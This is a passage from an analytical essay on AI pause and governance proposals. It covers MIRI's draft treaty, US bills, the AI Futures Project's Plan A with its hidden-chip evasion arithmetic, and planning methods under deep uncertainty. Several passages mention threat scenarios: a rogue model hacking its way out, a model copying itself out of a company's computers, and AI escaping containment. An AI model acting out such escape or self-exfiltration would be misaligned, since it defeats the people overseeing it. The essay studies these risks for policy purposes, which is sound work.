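Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In MIRI's draft, the limits on training provide the trigger and the Executive Council is the adjudicator, but the conditions for lifting the halt are left open. The two organisations differ most on how practical it is to check compliance. Scher and colleagues consider it practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that past inspection regimes took decades to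 build.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, thought Anthropic was ignoring a step it could take immediately. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he suggested that the company with the best model should refuse to use it for frontier research but give everyone else access, so that the frontier wouldn't advance. The frontier could still advance, though, because others could use the model to overtake its maker. His scheme would mainly stop one company from pulling far ahead. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he makes a fair point that Anthropic was still using its best model to speed up its own research.

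In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

### How near have law and policy come?

Members of Congress first proposed powers to stop individual models. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The bill followed a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, which fits Cappelen and colleagues' view that accidents make restrictions more likely. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that included a power to block releases and would also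 have overridden state AI laws.

By early December there were three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies do.

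The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to a halt. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read the draft as letting the Center effectively ban fully automated AI research.

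The proposals also differ on the burden of proof. Under the MONITOR and SAFE bills, a developer would have to satisfy the government first. Anthropic's narrower draft legislation would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Someone would presumably have to show that the threat existed, and Anthropic's experience with biological weapons suggests that this could take longer than building the next model.

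None of the three proposals would prohibit superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban and for a pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), but no such bill is close to passing. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, limits on the pace of development would probably not begin until the middle of 2028. A new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

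American law would also bind only developers within its reach. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful. They think slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models and might steal American methods.

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could give the public better information than the companies do, but these commitments don't require anyone to stop development.

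There is still only a request for international action. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Governments would still be at the beginning of MIRI's staged plan.

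## What does a fully written-out plan look like, and does it hold up?

MIRI's draft treaty sets out the rules for a halt but leaves open how the halt would end. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes an ending. It is a year-by-year story of what the group calls Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI down, use the extra time to make it safe, and around 2040 hand it some of the powers of government. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, used to work at OpenAI. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in extinction or in a few people holding power permanently.

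Plan A is the nearest anyone has come to a complete plan. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, writes in a follow-up post on further research, also titled *Plan A* (2026), that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the most comprehensive vision available. The detail gives critics plenty to attack, and Larsen and his co-authors welcome that. They think most AI proposals stop looking workable once someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal succeeds.

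### From a deal in 2029 to a handover around 2040

When the AI Futures Project released the plan, it explained that its authors expected superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. In the story, the US government concludes after a series of alarming new models that it has lost control of events, but it fears that slowing down alone would let China overtake the US. So in 2029 it offers China a joint system of regulation, and China accepts.

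Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, goes through its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They start with the chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design the best AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, so both governments can order those companies to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check.

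Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. But most of them sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them difficult to hide, and investigators can trace many of the rest through sales records. The project estimates that the two governments would find 98.5%.

The owners then move these chips into licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other country can check what the chips are doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is slightly less optimistic and concludes that governments could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, governments would install special-purpose hardware in the data centres and build another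 centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive information without revealing it.

From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. The companies publish their research, so dozens of others catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts, the governments stop raising the ceiling. The plan relies on containing these systems until people have good reason to trust them.

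Huge numbers of these systems then do alignment research on a far larger scale than the automated research companies are trying today. Others transform the economy. AI does most white-collar work, and Americans receive a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

Around 2040, once people are very sure the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". For example, an aligned AI would control the nuclear weapons and could refuse if a leader ordered a launch for no reason, but human leaders would still decide everyday policy. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after, but Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems think they need that long.

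Alexander gives the expert-level systems about ten years to solve alignment, but a pause in the mid-2030s leaves only about five before the handover. The handover will also trouble some readers. If people can't take back the powers they hand over, they have permanently given up part of their control over the world, which is close to what the plan is meant to prevent. The handover differs from a takeover because people would choose it after years of evidence and would keep control of policy.

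### The hidden 1.5%

Alexander gives several reasons not to spend fifty years on this. Arms treaties tend to collapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A longer wait also raises the chance of another catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Better methods may eventually let somebody train a dangerous model on a few scattered computers. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could be using them to train military AI the whole time. The project calculates that such a government would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

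A simplified calculation shows what this deadline depends on. Let *s* be the hidden share of the world's AI chips, and let *a* be the factor by which the secret project's methods become more efficient each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the project becomes dangerous once it can do as much with its hidden chips as the whole world could do when the deal began. That takes *t* years, where

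s × aᵗ = 1, so t = log(1/s) / log(a)

If the hidden share is 1.5%, the project has to make its chips about 67 times (1/0.015) as productive. If its methods improve 1.5-fold each year, this takes log(67) / log(1.5) = 10.4 years, which is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate. Other assumptions give very different deadlines.

| Hidden share of chips | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
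|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 14.8 years | 8.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 6.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 3% | 8.6 years | 5.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 10% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |

The top row matches one branch of the scenario, in which a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip in 2023) and the world has about 200 million.

Doubling the hidden share from 1.5% to 3% shortens the deadline by less than two years, even if methods improve slowly. Faster progress in methods shortens it much more. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited for recent years, the deadline for a 1.5% hidden share falls from over ten years to less than four. So the 98.5% figure matters less than how well governments can slow progress in methods.

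The authors understand this. They want companies to improve their models mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can count, and much less by inventing better methods. But they also want companies to publish their research, which would let a secret project read about any improvement. They hope publication will discourage invention, because rivals could copy a new method immediately. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a company still gains by being first. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since conceded that slowing the development of new methods will depend mostly on regulators.

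Another commenter imagined how that might go. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a training technique that makes its model subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom are busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that is harming fish. Companies in Europe and America copy the technique before the regulator can get the president's attention. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than half. If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, halving that pace means they improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year. A project with 1.5% of the chips would then have a deadline of about seven and a half years. Counting from 2029, that deadline would fall soon after the pause began.

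Even a decade from 2029 would end in 2039, just before the planned handover. The authors answer that inspectors will have much better tools by then, including good lie detectors, so a project probably couldn't stay secret. They estimate about a 10% chance that one would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040. Hidden chips also wear out, perhaps after five years, and having to replace them would make a project easier to catch.

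Cheats might try to train models without specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. This estimate also depends on training methods. If those methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the same model would need only 0.1 to 0.2% of those devices after ten years.

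The authors worry more about the deal breaking down. They estimate about a 50% chance that it would dissolve or become badly degraded by 2040. If the risk were constant, that would be roughly 6% a year, and only about 15% of such deals would survive for thirty years. This risk is their main reason for preferring Plan A to a long halt. The 50% figure is a guess, though, and Alexander's examples are all treaties that failed, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and the Montreal Protocol since 1989.

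A breakdown could also be worse than having no deal, because countries would resume the race with many more chips. The plan therefore has each side build new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. American ones might go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. One commenter proposed dismantling the chip factories instead, since a country that wanted to race again would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them. An author replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, although a small hidden stock of chips would then give its owner a bigger advantage.

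### What the authors claim for it

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors chose to have America act wisely in the story, while other countries act in their own interest and try to cheat when cheating would benefit them. But the authors present what happens after the deal as a forecast, so critics can fairly object if those later steps look unlikely.

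The authors think there is only a 5 to 20% chance that the world will adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if it does, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. But he thinks the chance that people lose control of AI on the present course is more than 50%, so by his estimates the plan would greatly reduce the danger, which would make it an actionable solution.

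Alexander gives two reasons for writing down a plan with such poor odds. One is to set a standard for other proposals. When a politician calls for a ban on data centres, or promises to retrain people who lose their jobs, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A. This is a useful question, but the comparison is unfair unless both proposals are judged on the same assumption. Plan A assumes that America makes only good decisions, and almost any serious proposal looks better on that assumption. MIRI's treaty might also end well in such a world, but readers can't compare the two until somebody writes that scenario. Larsen has asked for competing scenarios of this kind.

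His other reason comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already available. For example, Friedman made the case for floating exchange rates in 1953, when governments were committed to fixed ones. The fixed system broke down in the early 1970s, and the major economies let their currencies float.

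Friedman's argument explains why someone might write a detailed plan that no government wants, but it doesn't show that the plan is good, because governments in a crisis also adopt bad ideas that happen to be ready. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers that officials had sought for years, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Politicians will probably use the parts of a plan that suit them. For example, a government could adopt Plan A's controls on chips and ignore its rules on openness and sharing power.

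### Can AI stay at the level of human experts for years?

Many readers found the long pause harder to believe than the treaty. One commenter couldn't take seriously a story in which people still had a choice about handing over power after ten years with millions of human-level AI systems and fully public research. The commenter expected superintelligence within a few years of such systems appearing.

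An author asked who would build it, since under the deal inspectors would watch all legal AI research and a secret project would have too few chips. This answers the version of the objection in which technology simply moves on, because people would be deliberately holding it back. The commenter replied that the permitted systems were the danger, because a million digital minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would not stay within anybody's political order.

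The plan allows for this. If people couldn't safely contain systems at the level of top experts, governments would pause at a lower level. If alignment took longer than expected, they would extend the pause. Each change is sensible, but weaker systems would make slower progress on alignment, so pausing at a lower level would probably mean pausing for longer. The hidden project and the risk of the deal collapsing limit how long the pause can last. The plan could therefore fail if containment were somewhat harder and alignment took somewhat longer than expected, even if both problems were solvable.

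Inspectors would also have to tell permitted research from forbidden research. The authors admit that solving alignment would probably also reveal some better ways of training AI. With vast numbers of expert AI systems working on alignment, those improvements could be large. AI would stay at the human level only if regulators kept recognising dangerous improvements and stopped people from using them, even though the AI systems doing the research might understand it much better than the regulators did.

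### Who gives up what?

The plan explains in detail why China would agree. The Chinese government shares some of the American worries about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would be a gain. A commenter objected that this treats China and its leaders as the same. A deal that made the average Chinese citizen much richer might still reduce the power of Xi Jinping and the people around him. Another reader replied that those leaders would be in more danger if America won the race.

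The blogger Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a bigger problem is that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American methods, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as a way of holding China down. Both governments could be terrified of losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead.

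The authors tested China's motives carefully but assumed that the United States would cooperate, even though it would have to give up its lead and has more to lose than China. This seriously weakens the plan as evidence that a deal is possible.

A reader of the announcement noticed another assumption, that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and relations with China as a single problem. The reader thought most politicians see them as two separate problems. The reader also doubted that leaders who came to believe in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The government could take over the AI companies, and a candidate who promised to do so might beat one who offered a complicated treaty.

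Real diplomacy on AI between the US and China has only just begun. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Agreeing to a dialogue is much easier than agreeing to allow inspectors into each other's data centres.

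Some of the technical preparation could go ahead without a deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a consortium to develop verification technology, shared facilities for testing the hardware, and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the United States to extend its lead in AI to gain more time. Both recommendations make sense for a government that hasn't decided whether it wants a deal, but with a larger lead, the United States would have to give up more in one.

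### If progress turns out to be slow

Alexander says that Plan A's slow world would still grow faster than the fast world most AI enthusiasts expect, and would cure cancer by 2035, for example. But this holds only if superintelligence is close. If AI is only on course to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he writes, then he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that it would matter, because a slowdown would delay those inventions for no benefit and leave people with weaker tools for their other problems. One reader supposed that mishandling a slow transition was still better than mishandling a fast one, which is probably right if both are reasonably likely.

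Parts of the plan would impose little burden if AI progress were slow. A ceiling on capabilities doesn't stop anyone who is nowhere near it. The plan's estimate for the first monitoring hardware is less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre. The larger burdens are the temporary shutdown at the start, which a commenter expected to cause a stock market crash, and the new powers governments would have over computing. Both would come early, before anyone could be sure how fast AI was progressing. The plan would be easier to defend if it specified what evidence of slow progress would lead governments to relax the rules.

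### Four months later

The forecasters soon had the opposite problem. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

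They calculated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, filtered to match the 1.7 figure, had a median of February 2027.

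These methods differ less than they appear to, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the new forecasts and several of the calculations depend on it. That assessment was uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of it. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a similar concern from Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano had been more hopeful than Yudkowsky in their dispute.

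If the new forecasts are right, Plan A's dates no longer work. The plan has governments pause in the mid-2030s, but the systems at which they would pause might exist before the 2029 deal. A president who took office in January 2029, after an election campaign about AI, would be too late to make the decision. Alexander estimates that even if work on the monitoring equipment started in December 2026, the equipment would not be ready until some time between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

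The hidden chips would be more dangerous as well. The ten-year deadline is based on the assumption that a secret project has to do most of the work of developing powerful AI on its own. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. A secret project that started with a stolen model could skip years of that work, even without extra chips.

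The authors now want companies across the industry to pause or greatly slow down, ideally followed by an international agreement. This partly reverses the order of the plan, since companies would stop before governments had built the system for checking on them. Governments could start with cruder checks, because it is easier to see that a data centre has been switched off than to work out what its chips are computing. A short, near-total pause might therefore need less equipment than a permanent ceiling. The plan already includes a hasty stopgap deal, which governments later replace with a sturdier one.

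The AI Futures Project said in July that it needed a concrete timeline to write a concrete story, and that it wanted something like Plan A soon because nobody knew how much time was left. The order of Plan A's steps may still be right, but under the new forecasts governments would lose most of the years in which they would raise the ceiling gradually and learn from each rise. Those years were a large part of the reason to expect the plan to work.

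### Plans for when governments won't act

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who co-wrote Plan A, had taken a different approach in October 2025. He sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will there might be, and asked what people should do in each case.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time it gives for safety work |
|---|---|---|
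| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, without such an agreement | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Some of its lead over rivals, probably a few months |
| D | A few dozen people at most, inside a company that mostly doesn't share their concern | Almost none beyond what they can do with a small share of its computing power |

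*AI 2040* labels its alternatives with letters similar to Greenblatt's and adds a Plan S for a shutdown. But it explores Plan A in far more detail than the others, whereas Greenblatt treated political will as something safety researchers mostly have to accept. His scheme works like a set of if-then commitments, except that the trigger is what people in power are willing to do rather than what a model can do.

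This makes it less inspiring but more useful to an engineer at a company that doesn't intend to pause. The engineer can't inspect Chinese data centres, but can decide which safety measures to try with the few people and chips available. Campaigners can also use the scheme to see what they would gain by moving the world up a row. Moving from D to C requires one company's leaders to agree, while moving from B to A requires at least two governments to agree.

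The plans further down are much less complete, and Greenblatt expected them to leave more risk. But *AI 2040* gives Plan A at most a one-in-five chance of happening, so by that estimate people will probably need one of the others.

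## How can one choose well without settling on one forecast?

Each of Greenblatt's plans suits a different amount of political will, and nobody knows how much there will be. AI forecasts can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines four months after publishing *AI 2040*. People who plan flood defences, water supplies and armies have faced similar uncertainty for decades, and some now act without first agreeing on a forecast.

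Under *deep uncertainty*, the people involved can't agree on what might happen, how likely it is, or how to value the results. One response is to look for robust actions, which are good enough in many futures but may not be the best in any of them.

### Testing plans until they fail

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet sailed south. Analysts at RAND had been building detailed computer models of combat, and colleagues who distrusted the models challenged the analysts to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The analysts declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how anyone could get insight from a model if nobody trusted its predictions.

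Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later developed a method called *robust decision making*, which uses models to find the futures in which a plan would fail. A model can be useful for this even if it predicts poorly. Analysts run a proposed plan through the model many times under different assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. A water company might learn, for example, that its plan fails only if demand grows quickly during a long drought. It can then amend the plan to cope with that combination and repeat the tests. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

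In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used the method to ask whether governments should tax carbon, subsidise cleaner technology, or do both. They tested each policy against 1,611 combinations of assumptions, according to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of such methods. A tax alone did best if climate change caused little damage and new technology spread easily. Otherwise the tax and subsidy together did better, and where they did worse, the difference was fairly small. They then had a computer search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion. The search ran for most of the time Robalino and Lempert spent writing up the study and found none.

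In a later and much larger study of the Colorado River, analysts tested plans against 24,000 possible futures and scored them on 26 criteria, including water supply, energy and recreation (Lempert 2016). They began their adaptive plans with the actions that helped in most futures and kept others in reserve.

The river analysts could use a hydrological model that their client already trusted. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development, so anyone who applies the method to AI has to rely more on judgement about what each policy would do in each future.

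### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between light rules, a halt, and a programme of preparation with triggers for tighter controls. It considers three possible futures. In the first, AI advances slowly. In the other two, AI advances fast and causes a serious failure, which people can correct only in the second. The numbers below are invented losses, so lower is better.

| | Slow progress | Fast, correctable failure | Fast, irreversible failure |
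|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| Halt | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Preparation with triggers | 15 | 20 | 60 |

No option is best everywhere. One way to compare them is by *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for that future:

regret = loss from the option − smallest loss available in that future

If progress is slow, the smallest loss is 5, so a government that chose a halt would have a regret of 40 − 5 = 35.

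| | Slow progress | Fast, correctable failure | Fast, irreversible failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Halt | 35 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Preparation with triggers | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the *minimax regret* rule, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is the halt. The government needed to know the losses to reach this answer, but not any probabilities.

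If an adviser thinks that preparation would limit the loss from an irreversible failure to 50 instead of 60, preparation's largest regret falls to 30 and the rule favours it. The answer changes at a loss of 55, and nobody could estimate such a number to within five points. The rule also favours preparation at the original figure of 60 if the loss from a halt under slow progress is more than 45.

Someone who is willing to use probabilities may get a different answer from the same table. If the three futures have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected losses are:

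- Light rules: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 34.5
- Halt: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 33
- Preparation: 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 25.5

Preparation is the best option by a comfortable margin. The halt would be better only if the chance of an irreversible failure rose to about 33%, with the probabilities of the other two futures keeping the same ratio to each other.

So people who disagree about a halt can use the method to find out which estimates they disagree on. In this example, they need to argue about how much preparation would help in the worst future and how likely that future is. The method doesn't help them settle either question. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky will put preparation's loss in the worst future close to 100, and someone who agrees with Christiano will put it much lower.

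Minimax regret also has a strange weakness, because adding an option that nobody following the rule would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose a lobbyist adds a proposal to subsidise AI, with losses of −5 (a small gain), 60 and 100. Its largest regret is 80, so it is not chosen. But the best result under slow progress is now −5, which raises the halt's largest regret to 45 and leaves preparation's at 40. The recommendation therefore changes from a halt to preparation.

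Analysts who use robust decision making often prefer to count the futures in which an option does well enough. If the acceptable loss is 40, the halt passes in all three futures and the others pass in two. If it is 30, the halt and preparation tie at two. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that counting futures may bring back the probabilities that planners claimed not to have. Each future counts the same unless planners say otherwise, much as if all were equally likely.

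Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer. They compare the approach to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, with futures as the voters and options as the candidates. This gives some reason to choose an option that is acceptable in many futures over one that is excellent in a few. But the result depends on which futures someone chose to list.

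### First steps and signals for changing course

A government can make the choice in stages. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, describes plans that combine a few immediate actions with a framework for choosing later ones. Planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough, and what could replace it. They often draw the result like a metro map, with lines for the actions and stations for the points where people can switch between them.

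London's flood defences depend on a plan of this kind, called Thames Estuary 2100. It includes raising the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier in two stages, the first by 0.3 or 0.6 metres depending on the place. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet about the plan, gives the threshold for doing this. Engineers estimate the water level at Southend that has only a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year, and the threshold is reached when that estimate passes 5.24 metres above the standard reference height. For the end of the century, the plan keeps several options open, including improving the existing Barrier, adding space to store floodwater, and building a new barrier.

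According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check indicators such as sea level rise, the number of homes and the condition of the defences every five years, and update the Thames Estuary 2100 plan every ten. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that, at the first full review, the agency brought forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a long-term replacement for the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The agency gave accelerating sea level rise as a reason for moving some milestones.

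The original dates were too late, but the planners had arranged to find that out while they still had decades to act. Anthropic also reviewed its safety policy regularly, and eventually removed its most demanding promise. The Environment Agency is in an easier position than Anthropic because no competitor would gain by building lower flood walls.

Planners also need to choose signals carefully. Catastrophic floods are so rare that thirty years without one reveal little about whether the danger is growing. The average sea level changes more steadily and gives an earlier warning. Similarly, the absence of an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that AI is safe, and officials would learn more from trends in what models can do and how often safeguards fail.

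### Abilities that suit many crises

Military planners used to design forces around a particular war. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 study for the US Defense Department, Davis recommends planning for abilities that would be useful in many circumstances, within a limited budget. Planners list a wide range of possible conflicts, look for difficult operations common to many of them, and build units that commanders can combine in different ways.

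Davis would specify what a force must achieve and leave open how to achieve it. For example, the force might have to stop an invading army within 100 kilometres. Since such an army can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, commanders would need good communications and surveillance almost from the first day. They would also have to deal with enemy air defences, which they could do by destroying them, flying stealthy aircraft past them, or firing from a distance. Planners can set such a requirement long before anyone knows which war is coming or which weapons will work best.

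*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to government planning for AI crises. It begins with a cautionary example from Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for people spreading a disease without having symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

They collected AI scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that seemed most vivid, for each kind they picked three features with two possible values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had repeatedly improved itself.

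They then listed 65 abilities a government might need, such as containing a model that people are already using. For each scenario, raters decide whether each ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Governments can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious one might want abilities that help often and rarely do harm, while another might care only about the worst cases.

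The pilot covered 13 of the 65 abilities. The researchers judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of these in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only abilities that would stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions would do so in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use would do so in 32%, more than any other ability. Coordination would help in many crises but would seldom be enough to stop one.

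Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each ability, so the ratings are not a sound basis for a budget. They say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking. Some of their advice, such as naming in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, takes few enough resources to be worth following anyway.

### Resilience when prevention fails

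Most company safety policies aim to prevent harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect what developers, governments and others would do together if prevention failed. Even safeguards that work 99% of the time would let something through eventually. Over 100 independent dangerous incidents, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

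Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they didn't act when they had promised to.

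The registry resembles an if-then commitment, but it involves more parties and includes a penalty. It borrows from international health rules that require countries to report outbreaks and from the shared scale that nuclear agencies use to classify accidents. Nobody has tried it with AI. Mengesha admits that companies have reasons to stay vague, and still thinks preventive work matters most for existential risk, so the registry would supplement that work.

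In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, went further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing for resilience over non-proliferation. Non-proliferation policies aim to keep powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or restricting the release of open models. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these policies would be hard to enforce as knowledge spread and training costs fell. They also thought the policies would concentrate power and make society depend on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody.

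They would put more of the defences where an attack arrives. When someone asks a model to write a polite email with a link, the model often can't tell whether that person is a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email filter or web browser can check where the link leads. Similarly, laboratories can strengthen their defences against pathogens, and software companies can strengthen theirs against hackers, whether or not an attacker uses AI.

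The case for resilience depends partly on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They acknowledged that some of their proposals, such as encouraging competition and open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Others, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, would help whether or not their forecast is right. Resilience is therefore only partly a robust strategy, and its supporters and opponents still have to argue about whether to restrict open models.

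The speed-up METR reported in November 2026 doesn't refute that forecast, because it concerns how quickly one company improves its models, not how quickly other businesses adopt them. But a system could escape control inside the company that built it before any other business adopted it.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with members of the *AI 2027* team, whose forecasts were very different from theirs. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments needed to be able to track what was happening inside AI companies. They didn't have to agree on when such AI would arrive to support those measures. But they didn't agree on a halt or a ceiling on capabilities, the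 proposals that depend most on that date.

### What about futures that nobody listed?

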